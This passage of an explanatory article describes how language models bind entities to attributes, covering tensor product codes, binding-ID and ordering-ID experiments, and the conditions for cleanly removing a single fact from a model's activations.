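# How neural networks represent relations and bindings between entities

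## What are relations and bindings in a neural network, and how are they studied?

A language model that reads "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." can usually answer questions about where each person lives. To do so, it must keep an internal record of which person goes with which country. Researchers call the link between a person and the right country a *binding*, and the kind of link, here residence, a *relation*. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have spent several years working out what these records look like in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

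The set of words in a text is not enough to determine where Alice lives. "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand" contains exactly the same words as "Alice lives in Thailand and Bob lives in France." A network that represented only which words were present would end up in the same state after either text. It would then give the same answer to "Where does Alice live?" both times, and one of those answers would be wrong. Representing more about each word, such as that Alice is a woman's name, that Thailand is in Asia, or that somebody lives somewhere, would not help, because none of this links Alice to a particular country.

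Psychologists encountered this problem first, in vision. In *The Binding Problem*, Anne Treisman (1996) observed that the brain codes the parts and properties of objects in a distributed way, so some mechanism has to join the information about each object and keep it separate from the rest. Her evidence went back to visual search experiments in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, in which Treisman and Gelade (1980) showed people cards with up to 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, people could identify it only by its combination of colour and shape, and search took about 60 milliseconds longer for each extra letter they had to check. When a single feature was enough (any blue letter, or any S), each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds. On their theory, the visual system registers features early and everywhere at once, but joining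 them into objects takes focused attention. Without attention, features "float free" and may recombine wrongly. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, people who concentrate on black digits on either side of three coloured letters sometimes report a coloured digit or a black letter.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that whether neural networks could bind arbitrary items was a central issue for the network models of the mind that researchers built in the 1980s. Unlike the word-set network above, a modern transformer receives the words in order and keeps a separate vector for each. This gives it the information it needs to form bindings, but researchers have to run experiments to learn how it uses that information.

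An *entity* is a person, place or thing that a text or a stored fact is about. An *attribute*, which papers on editing a model's knowledge call the object, is what a relation links the entity to. An entity, a relation and an attribute make a *relational fact*, which researchers write as a triple such as (Alice, lives in, France), where France is the attribute. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) treats the entity and relation as two coordinates that together identify an attribute. A network can get the entity wrong, giving Bob's country when asked for Alice's, or the relation, giving the language of Paris when asked for its country.

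### Facts in the text and facts in the weights

An *in-context fact* is one that the text itself states. Nothing in the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, connects this Alice to France. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that the binding must therefore be in the *activations*, the vectors that the network computes anew for each text. A *stored fact*, such as (Paris, country, France), is one that the network learned in training and holds in its weights.

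Many questions require a model to combine a binding given in the text with a relation stored in its weights. In an example from Feng and Steinhardt's paper, the prompt says which country's capital each person lives in, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to use the text to link Bob to Thailand and then recall that Thailand's capital is Bangkok.

Findings about facts given in context, such as a link between Alice and France, need separate evidence before they can be extended to facts stored in the weights, such as the link between Paris and France. Experimenters can pair items at random when they supply the facts in context. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) did this with lists of nouns and action words, drawing new pairs on every trial so that the noun alone carried no information about its partner. Paris, however, had the same country throughout training,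 which makes it hard to separate a record of that fact from the network's general representation of the city. The location of a stored fact is also less certain, because it may have copies in many components, whereas an in-context fact enters at known words in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a component with a strong effect on an answer may capture only a small part of the mechanism. Edits differ too, since an edit to activations lasts for one text, while an edit to weights changes the network's response to every text that follows.

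### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the *residual stream*. If *h* is the stream at one token, a layer performs two additions:

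h′ = h + attention(all available tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

As Elhage and colleagues stress, what one layer writes to the vector stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128. Different pieces of information can therefore sit in different *subspaces*, sets of directions that a later component can read separately. This is why "Alice" and "lives in France" could plausibly share a vector and still be distinguishable.

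*Attention* moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream: a *query* at the token doing the reading, and a *key* and a *value* at each token it could read from. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the number of dimensions in these vectors, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, and writes a linear transformation of the result into the residual stream of the token doing the reading. Because the head computes where to read (from queries and keys) separately from what to copy (from values), it can find a token by one property and copy another property from it, which is roughly what answering a question like "Where does Bob live?" requires.

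The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) that follows processes each token separately, so it cannot move information between tokens, but it can combine what attention has brought in. Much of the research on stored facts places them in the MLP layers.

In language models of this kind, a token can read only from itself and earlier tokens, which limits how in-context binding can work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example "Tim loves tea", where no information about *tea* can reach *Tim*. In the two-person text, information about Alice can reach the vector at "France", but not the reverse, so any direct record of the pair has to be at "France" or a later token. The two tokens could also carry matching marks without either containing the other, and some models do use such marks. The last token of a question that follows the text can read from all of it.

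### Probes, patches and steering vectors

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To learn whether the vector *h* at "France" contains the resident's name, they would collect *h* from many texts with different names, fit a matrix *W* and a constant *b* so that *Wh + b* gives the highest score to the right name, and test the probe on new texts. High accuracy means that a simple linear reading of *h* can recover the name, but the probe may be detecting some other property that correlates with the right label. One standard check, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to train a second probe on random labels and count only how much more accurate the first probe is. Ravulapalli and colleagues used a stricter check for bindings, in which they kept each list of pairs identical and changed only the noun in the question. A probe that had detected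 only which words were present, or which came last, would have been right one time in eight. Theirs exceeded that accuracy by 37 percentage points on average.

*Activation patching* tests cause and effect. The experimenter runs the network on two texts, replaces part of its activations on one with the corresponding part from the other, and looks at what happens to the answer. Feng and Steinhardt ran the experiment on LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, with texts about two people and two countries. With names filled in for illustration, it goes like this:

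1. Run the model on the text about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and save the activations at every token and every layer.
2. Run it on a second text with the same wording, about Carol in Italy and Dave in Japan, and save those too.
3. In the first set, replace the activations at "France" with the ones from "Italy". Freeze everything else, including the later tokens "Bob" and "Thailand", which would otherwise change in response.
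4. Ask the model about Alice, then about Bob, and compare the probabilities it gives to each possible answer.

When the experimenters replaced the activations at "France" with those at "Italy" from a second text, the model gave Italy's answer when asked about Alice and still gave Thailand's when asked about Bob. The activations at "France" therefore affect the answer, but they don't hold the entire context, since the model didn't answer as if it had read only the second text. When the experimenters also replaced the activations at Alice's name with those at Carol's, the model gave Italy's answer when asked about Carol and nearly even odds across the options when asked about Alice.

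So the vector at "France" carries Alice's attribute in a form that the model uses, and swapping it doesn't disturb Bob's. But the patch moves everything at that token, so it cannot by itself separate the country from whatever ties the country to a person. The freezing in step 3 also matters because it keeps later tokens from responding to the new country as they would in an ordinary run.

A *steering vector* makes a finer cut. The experimenter averages the activations over many texts with some property, subtracts the average over texts without it, and adds the difference *v* to the activations in a new text:

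h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Subtraction can take information out: Feng and Steinhardt subtracted vectors of this kind to erase the pairing of people with countries, and accuracy dropped to chance. A related method starts from a probe's direction *w* and deletes the part of the activation that lies along it, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. Any such result needs a comparison with a random vector of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network somehow.

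### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a fact is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it, because later layers may never read the direction that the probe found.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) present the clearest case for bindings in *Slot Machines*, working mainly with the open model Qwen3-32B. They gave it descriptions of eight characters, one after another, and trained probes for each character's trait. The probes recovered a trait almost perfectly from the tokens describing its owner, and with high accuracy from the tokens describing the next character. For example, if Alice is tall and Bob is described after her, Bob's tokens also encode that Alice is tall.

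Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses the copy of a character's trait found on the neighboring character's tokens. They wrote short lists of characters in pairs, one version with a tall Alice and one where she had some other trait, and asked whether the list included anyone tall. Patching Alice's tokens from the first version into the second pushed the model towards "yes", but patching the tokens of Bob, her neighbor, had virtually no effect. When the question was who the tall character was, the answer also depended on the tokens of the character in question, and the copy had little effect.

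The model does use the copy for some questions. Patching Bob's tokens changed the answer when the question was who came *after* Alice. In another test, which asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits, a steering vector that altered the copied trait on Bob's tokens made the model more likely to report a conflict. Whether a fact is used therefore depends on the question, and a fact that seems unused for one question may matter for another. This makes it hard to certify that a fact has been removed.

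Errors provide a second kind of evidence. Ravulapalli and colleagues examined only the trials that models got wrong, in 14 open models that made enough mistakes to measure. A probe still identified the correct partner about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing among the eight listed words. To test whether this information could affect the output, they steered activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's prediction, without using the true answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, and random vectors of equal length corrected far fewer errors. But steering also made between 3 and 36 per cent of the originally correct answers wrong. In one model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even steering towards the true answer corrected only 18 per cent of errors, so the place where the probe could read the binding had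 little control over the output.

Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may alter several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use. Patching can transfer more information than intended. Bogdan and Lindsey chose steering for their test of opposite traits because activations patched in from a text with a real conflict would also have carried over the network's conclusion that a conflict existed. A null result is weak evidence too, because the network may still produce the same answer using a second copy of the information after the first is removed.

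In the two-person experiment, the patch changed the network's answer about Alice's country but not Bob's. This is encouraging, but the text gave only one fact about each person, so the experiment couldn't show whether the patch would damage other facts about Alice. A stricter test would add her job and her brother to the text, then check whether an intervention can remove the network's information about where Alice lives while it still answers correctly about her work, her family, France, and everyone else who lives there.

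## What kinds of code could hold a relation, and which would let one fact be removed?

Whether an experimenter can remove Alice's country without disturbing her job depends on how the network encodes the two facts. If each fact had its own neuron, switching off one neuron would remove only that fact. If all the facts share the same neurons, removal may still be possible, depending on the geometry of the vectors that encode them. Cognitive scientists worked out most of the possible encodings in the 1980s and 1990s, while arguing about whether neural networks could represent structured facts at all.

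### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionist networks, the term then used for neural network models of the mind, lacked structured representations. The sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary", but a unit that a researcher has labelled "John loves Mary" has no part that stands for Mary. Only the label has that structure, and the label has no effect on how the network runs.

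One possible repair was to represent "John loves Mary" with three active features: John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient. But when a second fact is added, this code, like a record of which words are present, can't distinguish some sentences with different meanings. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary".

A designer could instead give each complete fact its own feature. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this would take roughly as many features as a language has sentences. They cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

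Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" understands "the girl loves John", a property they called *systematicity*. Someone who had memorised a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, but real speakers are never like that. They concluded that the mind must build both thoughts from the same parts. They accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols, as computer hardware does, but thought the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would explain only how the symbols ran.

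### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered with a way to build structured representations out of vectors. He describes a structure as a set of *roles*, each with a *filler*. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the subject role and "dogs" fills the object role. Every filler has a vector *f* and every role has a vector *r*. To bind them, the network multiplies each number in *f* by each number in *r*, which gives a table called the outer product. It then adds up the tables for all the pairs:

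T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

"Dogs chase cats" gives a different sum, although it uses the same vectors for cats, dogs, subject and object. The two representations therefore share their parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

To read back the filler of role *j*, the network multiplies T by a vector *uⱼ* whose dot product is 1 with *rⱼ* and 0 with every other role vector. All the other terms vanish and T*uⱼ* = *fⱼ*. Such a vector exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest. If the role vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles), *uⱼ* is simply *rⱼ*. If they overlap and the network reads with *rⱼ* anyway, it gets the right filler plus a fraction of each of the others:

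T rⱼ = fⱼ + Σ (rᵢ · rⱼ) fᵢ, summing over every i other than j

This contamination is *crosstalk*, and its size is the overlap between the role vectors.

Roles like "agent" and "patient" don't solve the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally by themselves. Smolensky found the same trouble with pairs of letters. If the roles are "first" and "second", adding the table for *ab* to the table for *cd* gives exactly the sum for *ad* and *cb*. His remedy was to include the partner in the role, so that *a* fills the role "left of *b*". That role is itself a product of two vectors, which makes the whole binding a product of three. A relational fact fits the same form, with one vector each for the attribute, the relation and the entity:

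T = Σ attribute ⊗ relation ⊗ entity

Here ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the next. To find where Alice lives, the network multiplies T by the vector for "lives in" and then by the vector for Alice. The first multiplication gives a matrix that turns each person's vector into their country's vector. This matrix is close to a linear relational embedding.

Philosophers continued to dispute whether any of this answered the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) concluded that it was generally unclear whether the available models, including Smolensky's, explained systematicity without merely implementing a classical symbol system. This dispute matters less for removing facts than the overlaps do, because the overlaps cause crosstalk whichever side is right.

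### Subtracting one fact

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in France and works as a baker, while Bob lives in Thailand and works as a pilot. Let Alice's vector be (0.6, 0.8) and Bob's (0.8, −0.6), which are orthogonal. Let "lives in" be (1, 0) and "works as" be (0, 1). The combined role for Alice's residence is then (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and the one for Bob's residence is (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0). If each attribute gets its own row, the four facts add up to this table:

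| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Thailand | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Baker | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pilot | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

We find where Alice lives by taking the dot product of each row with (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). France scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, Thailand scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and both jobs score 0. We delete the fact by subtracting its term, which here sets the France row to zero. Every score for Alice's country is then 0, and the scores for the other three questions are unchanged. If Carol also lived in France, subtracting Alice's term would leave Carol's in that row.

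The removal is exact even though Alice's country and Bob's country use the same two columns. Zeroing column 1, the equivalent of switching off a neuron, would instead lower the score for Alice's country to 0.64 and the score for Bob's to 0.36, weakening both facts without removing either.

The vectors can also overlap. Suppose every vector still has length 1, but Alice and Bob have a dot product of 0.2, as do "lives in" and "works as". The overlap between two combined roles is the product of the overlaps between their parts. Alice's residence therefore overlaps by 0.2 with Bob's residence, by 0.2 with Alice's job, and by 0.04 with Bob's job.

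An experimenter who knows the vectors for both France and the role can delete Alice's country by subtracting the exact term that binds them. One who knows only the role vector r₁ can read out T r₁ and subtract the term that binds this result to the role, which gives T′ = T − (T r₁)r₁ᵀ. The table gives the strength of each attribute when the network reads with the plain role vectors.

| Question | Before | After subtracting the exact term | After reading out and subtracting |
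|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Alice live? | France 1, Thailand 0.2, baker 0.2, pilot 0.04 | Thailand 0.2, baker 0.2, pilot 0.04 | Nothing |
| Where does Bob live? | Thailand 1, France 0.2, pilot 0.2, baker 0.04 | Thailand 1, pilot 0.2, baker 0.04 | Thailand 0.96, pilot 0.19 |
| What is Alice's job? | Baker 1, France 0.2, pilot 0.2, Thailand 0.04 | Baker 1, pilot 0.2, Thailand 0.04 | Baker 0.96, pilot 0.19 |
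| What is Bob's job? | Pilot 1, Thailand 0.2, baker 0.2, France 0.04 | Pilot 1, Thailand 0.2, baker 0.2 | Pilot 0.998, Thailand 0.19, baker 0.19 |

Subtracting the exact term does not damage other facts at any overlap, but subtracting a readout does, because the readout also contains a fifth of Bob's country and a fifth of Alice's job, and the subtraction removes those too. A fact whose role overlaps by *c* keeps 1 − *c*² of its strength. It loses 4 per cent at an overlap of 0.2, which a network would probably tolerate, but 25 per cent at 0.5. Deleting a probe's direction carries the same risk, because other facts may overlap with that direction.

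An experimenter could avoid the damage by reading with the exact vector *u₁*, which returns only France. But computing *u₁* requires knowing every other role in use, and nobody has a complete list of those roles for a language model.

After the exact subtraction, a network asked where Alice lives gets a faint signal for Thailand and for no other country. If it picks the country with the strongest signal, it will answer "Thailand". It would give the same answer if the text had never mentioned where Alice lives. A wrong answer after a deletion is therefore not evidence that the deletion damaged anything.

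Smolensky calculated that the overlap between two random unit vectors with N dimensions has an average size of about √(2/(π(N − 1))), which is 0.2 for 17 dimensions and 0.025 for 1,000. Crosstalk adds up across bindings, and with 1,000 dimensions its expected total is as large as the correct filler at about 40 bindings. Smolensky called this estimate very conservative, because many of the errors have opposite signs and cancel. But learned vectors aren't random, and those for two similar people or two related relations could easily overlap by far more than these averages.

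### Compressed products and dedicated units

Tensor products are large. With 100 numbers each for the entity, the relation and the attribute, T has a million entries, far more than a residual stream has. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, proposed compressing the product back to the size of its ingredients. He used *circular convolution*, which adds up the diagonals of the outer product. For two vectors *c* and *x* of length *n*, the result *z* also has length *n*:

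zⱼ = Σₖ cₖ xⱼ₋ₖ, with subscripts that wrap around at *n*

A matching operation, circular correlation, recovers *x* from *z* and *c* only approximately, with noise whose variance is proportional to 1/*n*. Plate therefore added a *clean-up memory*, which stores every known item and replaces a noisy vector with its closest match. He estimated that with this memory, 512 numbers could comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items.

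A compressed code is still a sum, so subtracting a fact's exact term removes exactly that fact. But the exact term is hard to get because the network's own readout is noisy. In Plate's design for a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off, the system removes the top item by reading it, cleaning it up and subtracting it. The system then moves the remaining items up one place using an approximate inverse, so repeated additions and removals gradually corrupt them. Plate noted that choosing a vector whose approximate inverse is exact prevents this corruption.

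Circular convolution also ignores order. If a network convolved the vectors for Alice, "admires" and Bob, it would get the same result for "Bob admires Alice". To distinguish the two, it would need separate role vectors for the admirer and the admired, or one of the order-sensitive variants of convolution that Plate describes.

The code at the other extreme gives each fact its own unit. Smolensky treats this as a special case of his scheme, in which every filler and role vector has a single active number, so each product does too. The overlaps are all zero, and an experimenter can delete a fact by switching off its unit. This code makes removal easiest, but it also leads to Fodor and Pylyshyn's explosion of features. A thousand people, 20 relations and a thousand possible attributes would need 20 million units, and what the network learned about one fact would not carry over to any other.

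### Evidence from language models

Recent experiments suggest that language models build at least some representations from reusable parts. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated the internal vectors of seven language models with tensor products followed by a single linear map. An approximation fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject still worked for sentences in which it was. That would be hard to explain if models had an unrelated feature for every pairing of a word with a position.

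In one of their edits, a network reads "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and they change the position of "clever" in its internal representation from the subject's adjective to the object's. The network then behaves as if the lawyer were the clever one. In Smolensky's terms, the edit subtracts one product and adds another, so it includes a removal, but it also immediately gives the word a new position.

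Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, ran a test closer to other researchers' patching experiments. They took sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and calculated how the activations should change if "linguist" were replaced with "actor", without running the model on the changed sentence. In three language models, the effects of these calculated patches correlated above 0.999 with those of ordinary patches.

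This is good evidence that researchers can edit a model's record of who did the seeing. It is weaker evidence that they can delete it, because Zhang and McCoy always replaced the old subject with a new one. Each of their template sentences also described a single event with one subject and one object, so no sentence contained two facts that used the same role. The tensor products accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in models built to produce sentence embeddings, but the reported minimum for the language models was only 60 per cent. The unexplained variance could hold a second copy of the fact, possibly in another kind of code. Feng and Steinhardt's results, for instance, point to vectors that models *add* to an entity and its attribute to mark them as a pair.

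### What counts as a clean removal

A removal is clean if it meets four conditions. For Alice's country, they are:

1. **The target fact is gone.** Asked where Alice lives, the network does no better than it would after a text that never said.
2. **The network still recognises the entity.** It can tell Alice from Bob and knows that the text mentioned her.
3. **The entity's other relations hold.** Alice is still a baker.
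4. **The same relation holds for other entities.** Bob still lives in Thailand, and Carol still lives in France.

The second condition can fail even when the subtraction is perfect. In a pure tensor code, Alice appears only inside the products for her facts, so if the text gave just one fact about her, deleting it would delete her too. Plate observed that the convolution of two vectors resembles neither of them, and suggested adding the fillers in separately where some resemblance is useful. In a network that did this, Alice's own vector would remain after all the facts about her were removed.

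Several other interventions look like deletion but meet only some of the conditions. *Replacing* an attribute subtracts the product for France and adds one for Italy. The old fact disappears and the rest may survive, but Alice still has a country, so the result doesn't show that the network can represent her without one. Feng and Steinhardt's patch from "Italy" was a replacement.

*Breaking a link* removes the connection between Alice and France while leaving both in the record. Feng and Steinhardt broke every link in a text, which reduced accuracy to chance. Breaking only Alice's link would be less effective, because with two people and two countries, a network that still linked Bob to Thailand could infer by elimination that Alice lived in France. The fact would then fail the first condition even though its own binding was gone. A fair test needs either more candidates or the mention of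 France removed as well.

*Erasing a relation* removes the direction for "lives in" from every fact. This deletes Alice's country and leaves her job intact if the two relations barely overlap, but it also deletes everyone else's country, which violates the fourth condition. An experimenter who asked only about Alice would see the same results as if only her country had been deleted. Removing Alice's own direction is the corresponding mistake with entities, because it deletes everything about her, including where she lives.

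## How do language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

Feng and Steinhardt explained their two-person experiment by proposing that the model numbers the pairs in a text and marks both members of each pair with the pair's number. They call the mark a *binding ID*. It works like a cloakroom tag, with one half on the coat and the matching half in its owner's pocket. For a text that puts Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the mechanism has four steps:

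1. The model numbers the pairs, 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand. The numbers don't depend on who the people are or which countries they live in.
2. It adds tag 0 to the activations at "Alice" and tag 1 to those at "Bob".
3. It adds the matching tags to the activations at "France" and "Thailand".
4. When a question names Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches his.

This explains the patch that replaced "France" with "Italy". Italy was the first country in its own text, so its vector carried tag 0, which matched Alice's. If the vector at "Italy" had contained Carol's name instead of a number, it would not have matched the question about Alice. Feng and Steinhardt call this property *factorizability*. The vector at each token splits into one part for what the thing is and another for which pair it belongs to, and nothing else in the vector affects the answer.

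The model might instead have paired each person with the nearest country. Feng and Steinhardt could test this because LLaMA and Pythia, the model families they studied, encode word position inside the attention computation and not in the residual stream. This lets an experimenter change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. When Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the two names' positions until they had swapped, the answers hardly changed. Swapping the countries' positions also left the pairs intact, although whichever country came later became somewhat more probable for both people. They treated this as a bias and corrected for it by subtracting each country's median log-probability before scoring.

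### Swapping the tags

Feng and Steinhardt then asked what form the tags take. Their hypothesis was simple addition:

vector at entity = f_E(entity) + b_E(k)

vector at attribute = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k)

Here *k* is the pair's number, *f* gives the vector for the entity or attribute itself, and *b* gives its tag. An entity's tag and its attribute's tag share a number but can be different vectors.

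To measure the tags, they averaged the activations of first-mentioned people over 500 sampled texts and subtracted the result from the same average for second-mentioned people. Because the names vary from text to text, their effects cancel out, leaving the difference between the tags, Δ_E = b_E(1) − b_E(0). The same procedure for countries gives Δ_A. Adding Δ_A at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the countries' tags, so that Alice's tag now matches Thailand's.

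The swap worked almost perfectly on LLaMA-30B. The table shows accuracy against the original text, so a score of zero means the model consistently assigned each person the other's attribute.

| Tags swapped | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
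| People's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

In the last row, two swaps restore the matches and the model answers correctly again. This is the most informative result, because an intervention that merely damaged the vectors would have done more damage when applied twice. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the direction of the difference matters.

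Models can also use the altered pairs in further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65B, the text gave the country whose capital each person lived in, and the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on. The model identified a person's favourite colour correctly 73 to 79 per cent of the time. Swapping one set of tags reduced this to 24 to 28 per cent, and swapping both restored it to 71 to 77 per cent.

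### Subtracting a tag

A swap only replaces one pairing with another, and the additive form makes it difficult to delete a pairing. In Smolensky's tensor products, each fact is a term in a sum, so an experimenter could in principle subtract it. Here the fact that Alice lives in France is a match between tags at two different tokens, so no vector contains it.

Suppose the experimenter subtracts Δ_E at "Bob" and Δ_A at "Thailand". This turns tag 1 into tag 0 at both tokens:

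| Token | Tag before | Tag after |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 |
| Thailand | 1 | 0 |

Alice's tag now matches both countries, and so does Bob's. The model can only guess between them, which explains why this subtraction reduced accuracy to chance in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment. The subtraction fails as a clean removal for two reasons. It was meant for Bob's pair, but it made Alice's country just as uncertain. It also left both countries in the record, so the model could still narrow Bob's country to two, which is more than it could learn from a text that never mentioned where he lived.

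With a third pair, say Carol and Italy, the mechanism implies that the model would still link Carol to Italy, because nothing else would share her tag. The model would confuse only the other two people's countries, and it would not lose either one.

The experimenter also cannot remove a pair's tag entirely, because the measurements give only differences between tags. Adding the same vector to every country's tag and subtracting it from every country's own vector *f* would leave all the activations unchanged. The data therefore don't determine what an untagged "France" would look like.

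A more promising deletion would change only the tag at "France", to a value that matches nobody's, and leave Bob's pair alone. Whether this works depends on how the model handles an unmatched tag. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so the head always reads from somewhere, and the model might answer a question about Alice with the country whose tag is closest to hers.

Feng and Steinhardt found that the distance between tags matters. On LLaMA-13B they gave both pairs the same tag, as in the table above, and then added new tags made by blending the differences they had measured. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the two pairs' new tags were close together but was high when they were far apart, even for blends well outside the range of the originals. The tags therefore behave like points in a continuous space, and the model can tell two pairs apart if their tags are far enough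 from each other. But these tests always moved the tags of a person and their country together, so they don't show what happens when only one of the two moves.

Feng and Steinhardt guessed that attention heads compare the tags, since a head scores a query against a key with a product that could measure how close two tags are. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives this guess some support by isolating one subspace of the queries and keys that carries the order of entities and another that carries their identity.

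### How widely models use tags

The tags that link entities to their attributes often still work when they are measured on one task and used on another. Feng and Steinhardt took texts about three people and three countries, erased the tags, and added back the differences between tags measured on other tasks. With three countries to choose from, chance accuracy was 33 per cent.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
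|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| Both lists in parallel ("Alice and Bob live in … respectively") | 87% |
| People and the fruit they like | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |
| Nothing added back | 30% |

The coloured shapes involve no people or countries, so the tags can't be specific to residence. A model can reuse this one mechanism for any relation, but the tags are less useful to someone who wants to remove a relation, because a tag marks that two things go together without specifying how.

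The swaps worked better in larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested. They took this as a sign that representations may become more structured, and easier to interpret, as models grow. Their evidence came from two families of models from 2023, tested on short artificial texts.

They also found an exception in a multiple-choice task. Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, read a list of options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then had to give the letter of the option that fitted a film review. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at the end of each option (for "Negative", at "ative" and the space after it) with activations from a list in which the letters were swapped. Those tokens had the same text in both lists, and the options came in the same order. The model switched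 almost completely to the other letters, which should not have happened if the tokens had held only the option and a tag.

In what Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*, the vector at an answer option contains that option's letter, with no tag linking the two. This might make the fact easier to delete, since both halves are in the same vector. But a model may use different binding mechanisms for different tasks, so an experimenter has to know which one it is using before choosing what to subtract.

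### Tags and order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt's numbers follow the order of the pairs, so the tag may simply record that order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that it largely does. They gave Llama2-7B texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on, then asked what one of the boxes contained. They collected the activations at the box's name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text had introduced them. They call this information an *ordering ID*.

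Shifting the activation further along this direction moved the model's answer to later objects in the text. In one text, Box Z held the coffee, and the objects after it were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. One step made the model answer "stone", two and three steps both gave "map", and four gave "string". Further steps gave "watch" and then "meat". One would expect the repeated "map" and the skipped "coat" if each place in the order covers a range along the direction instead of a single point.

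Dai and colleagues separated order from position by putting filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the text, which moved every box several tokens to the right without changing the order of the boxes. The coordinate along the main direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler. This also fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the tokens has little effect. The order of the text determines which tag a token gets, and once the tag is in the vector, moving the token doesn't change it.

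In another test, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes came in the same order but were unrelated, with an apple and Box E, for example, mentioned separately. The order still showed up in the activations of both, and the correlation between them was only slightly weaker. A model therefore seems to number things whether or not the text connects them. Matching numbers on an apple and a box are weak evidence that the model has recorded a relation between the two, and altering the numbers changes which things go together but not what the relation is.

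Dai and colleagues studied the box's name in the question, so their results don't show how order information enters the activations of the original text. Later research partly explains this. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), studies commonly find that models rely on order information, which forms at the entity's tokens in the intermediate layers and then moves to the last token. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) adds that the address in the question is based on a count of the facts stated so far, not the entities mentioned. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that order is only one of the cues models use to retrieve an attribute.

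### Reading the pairs from the activations

If tags link people to their attributes, a researcher should be able to list the facts a model has taken from a text by comparing tags, without asking the model anything. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool to do this for Tulu-2-13B. Each of their texts gave a country, a food and an occupation for each of two people, six facts in all.

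The reader has two parts. The first is a set of linear probes that detect which names, countries, foods and occupations appear, and at which tokens. The second measures how well the tags at two tokens match. Feng and colleagues assumed that some matrix *H* gives a high score to matching tags and a low one to all others:

score = b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′), which is high only when k = k′

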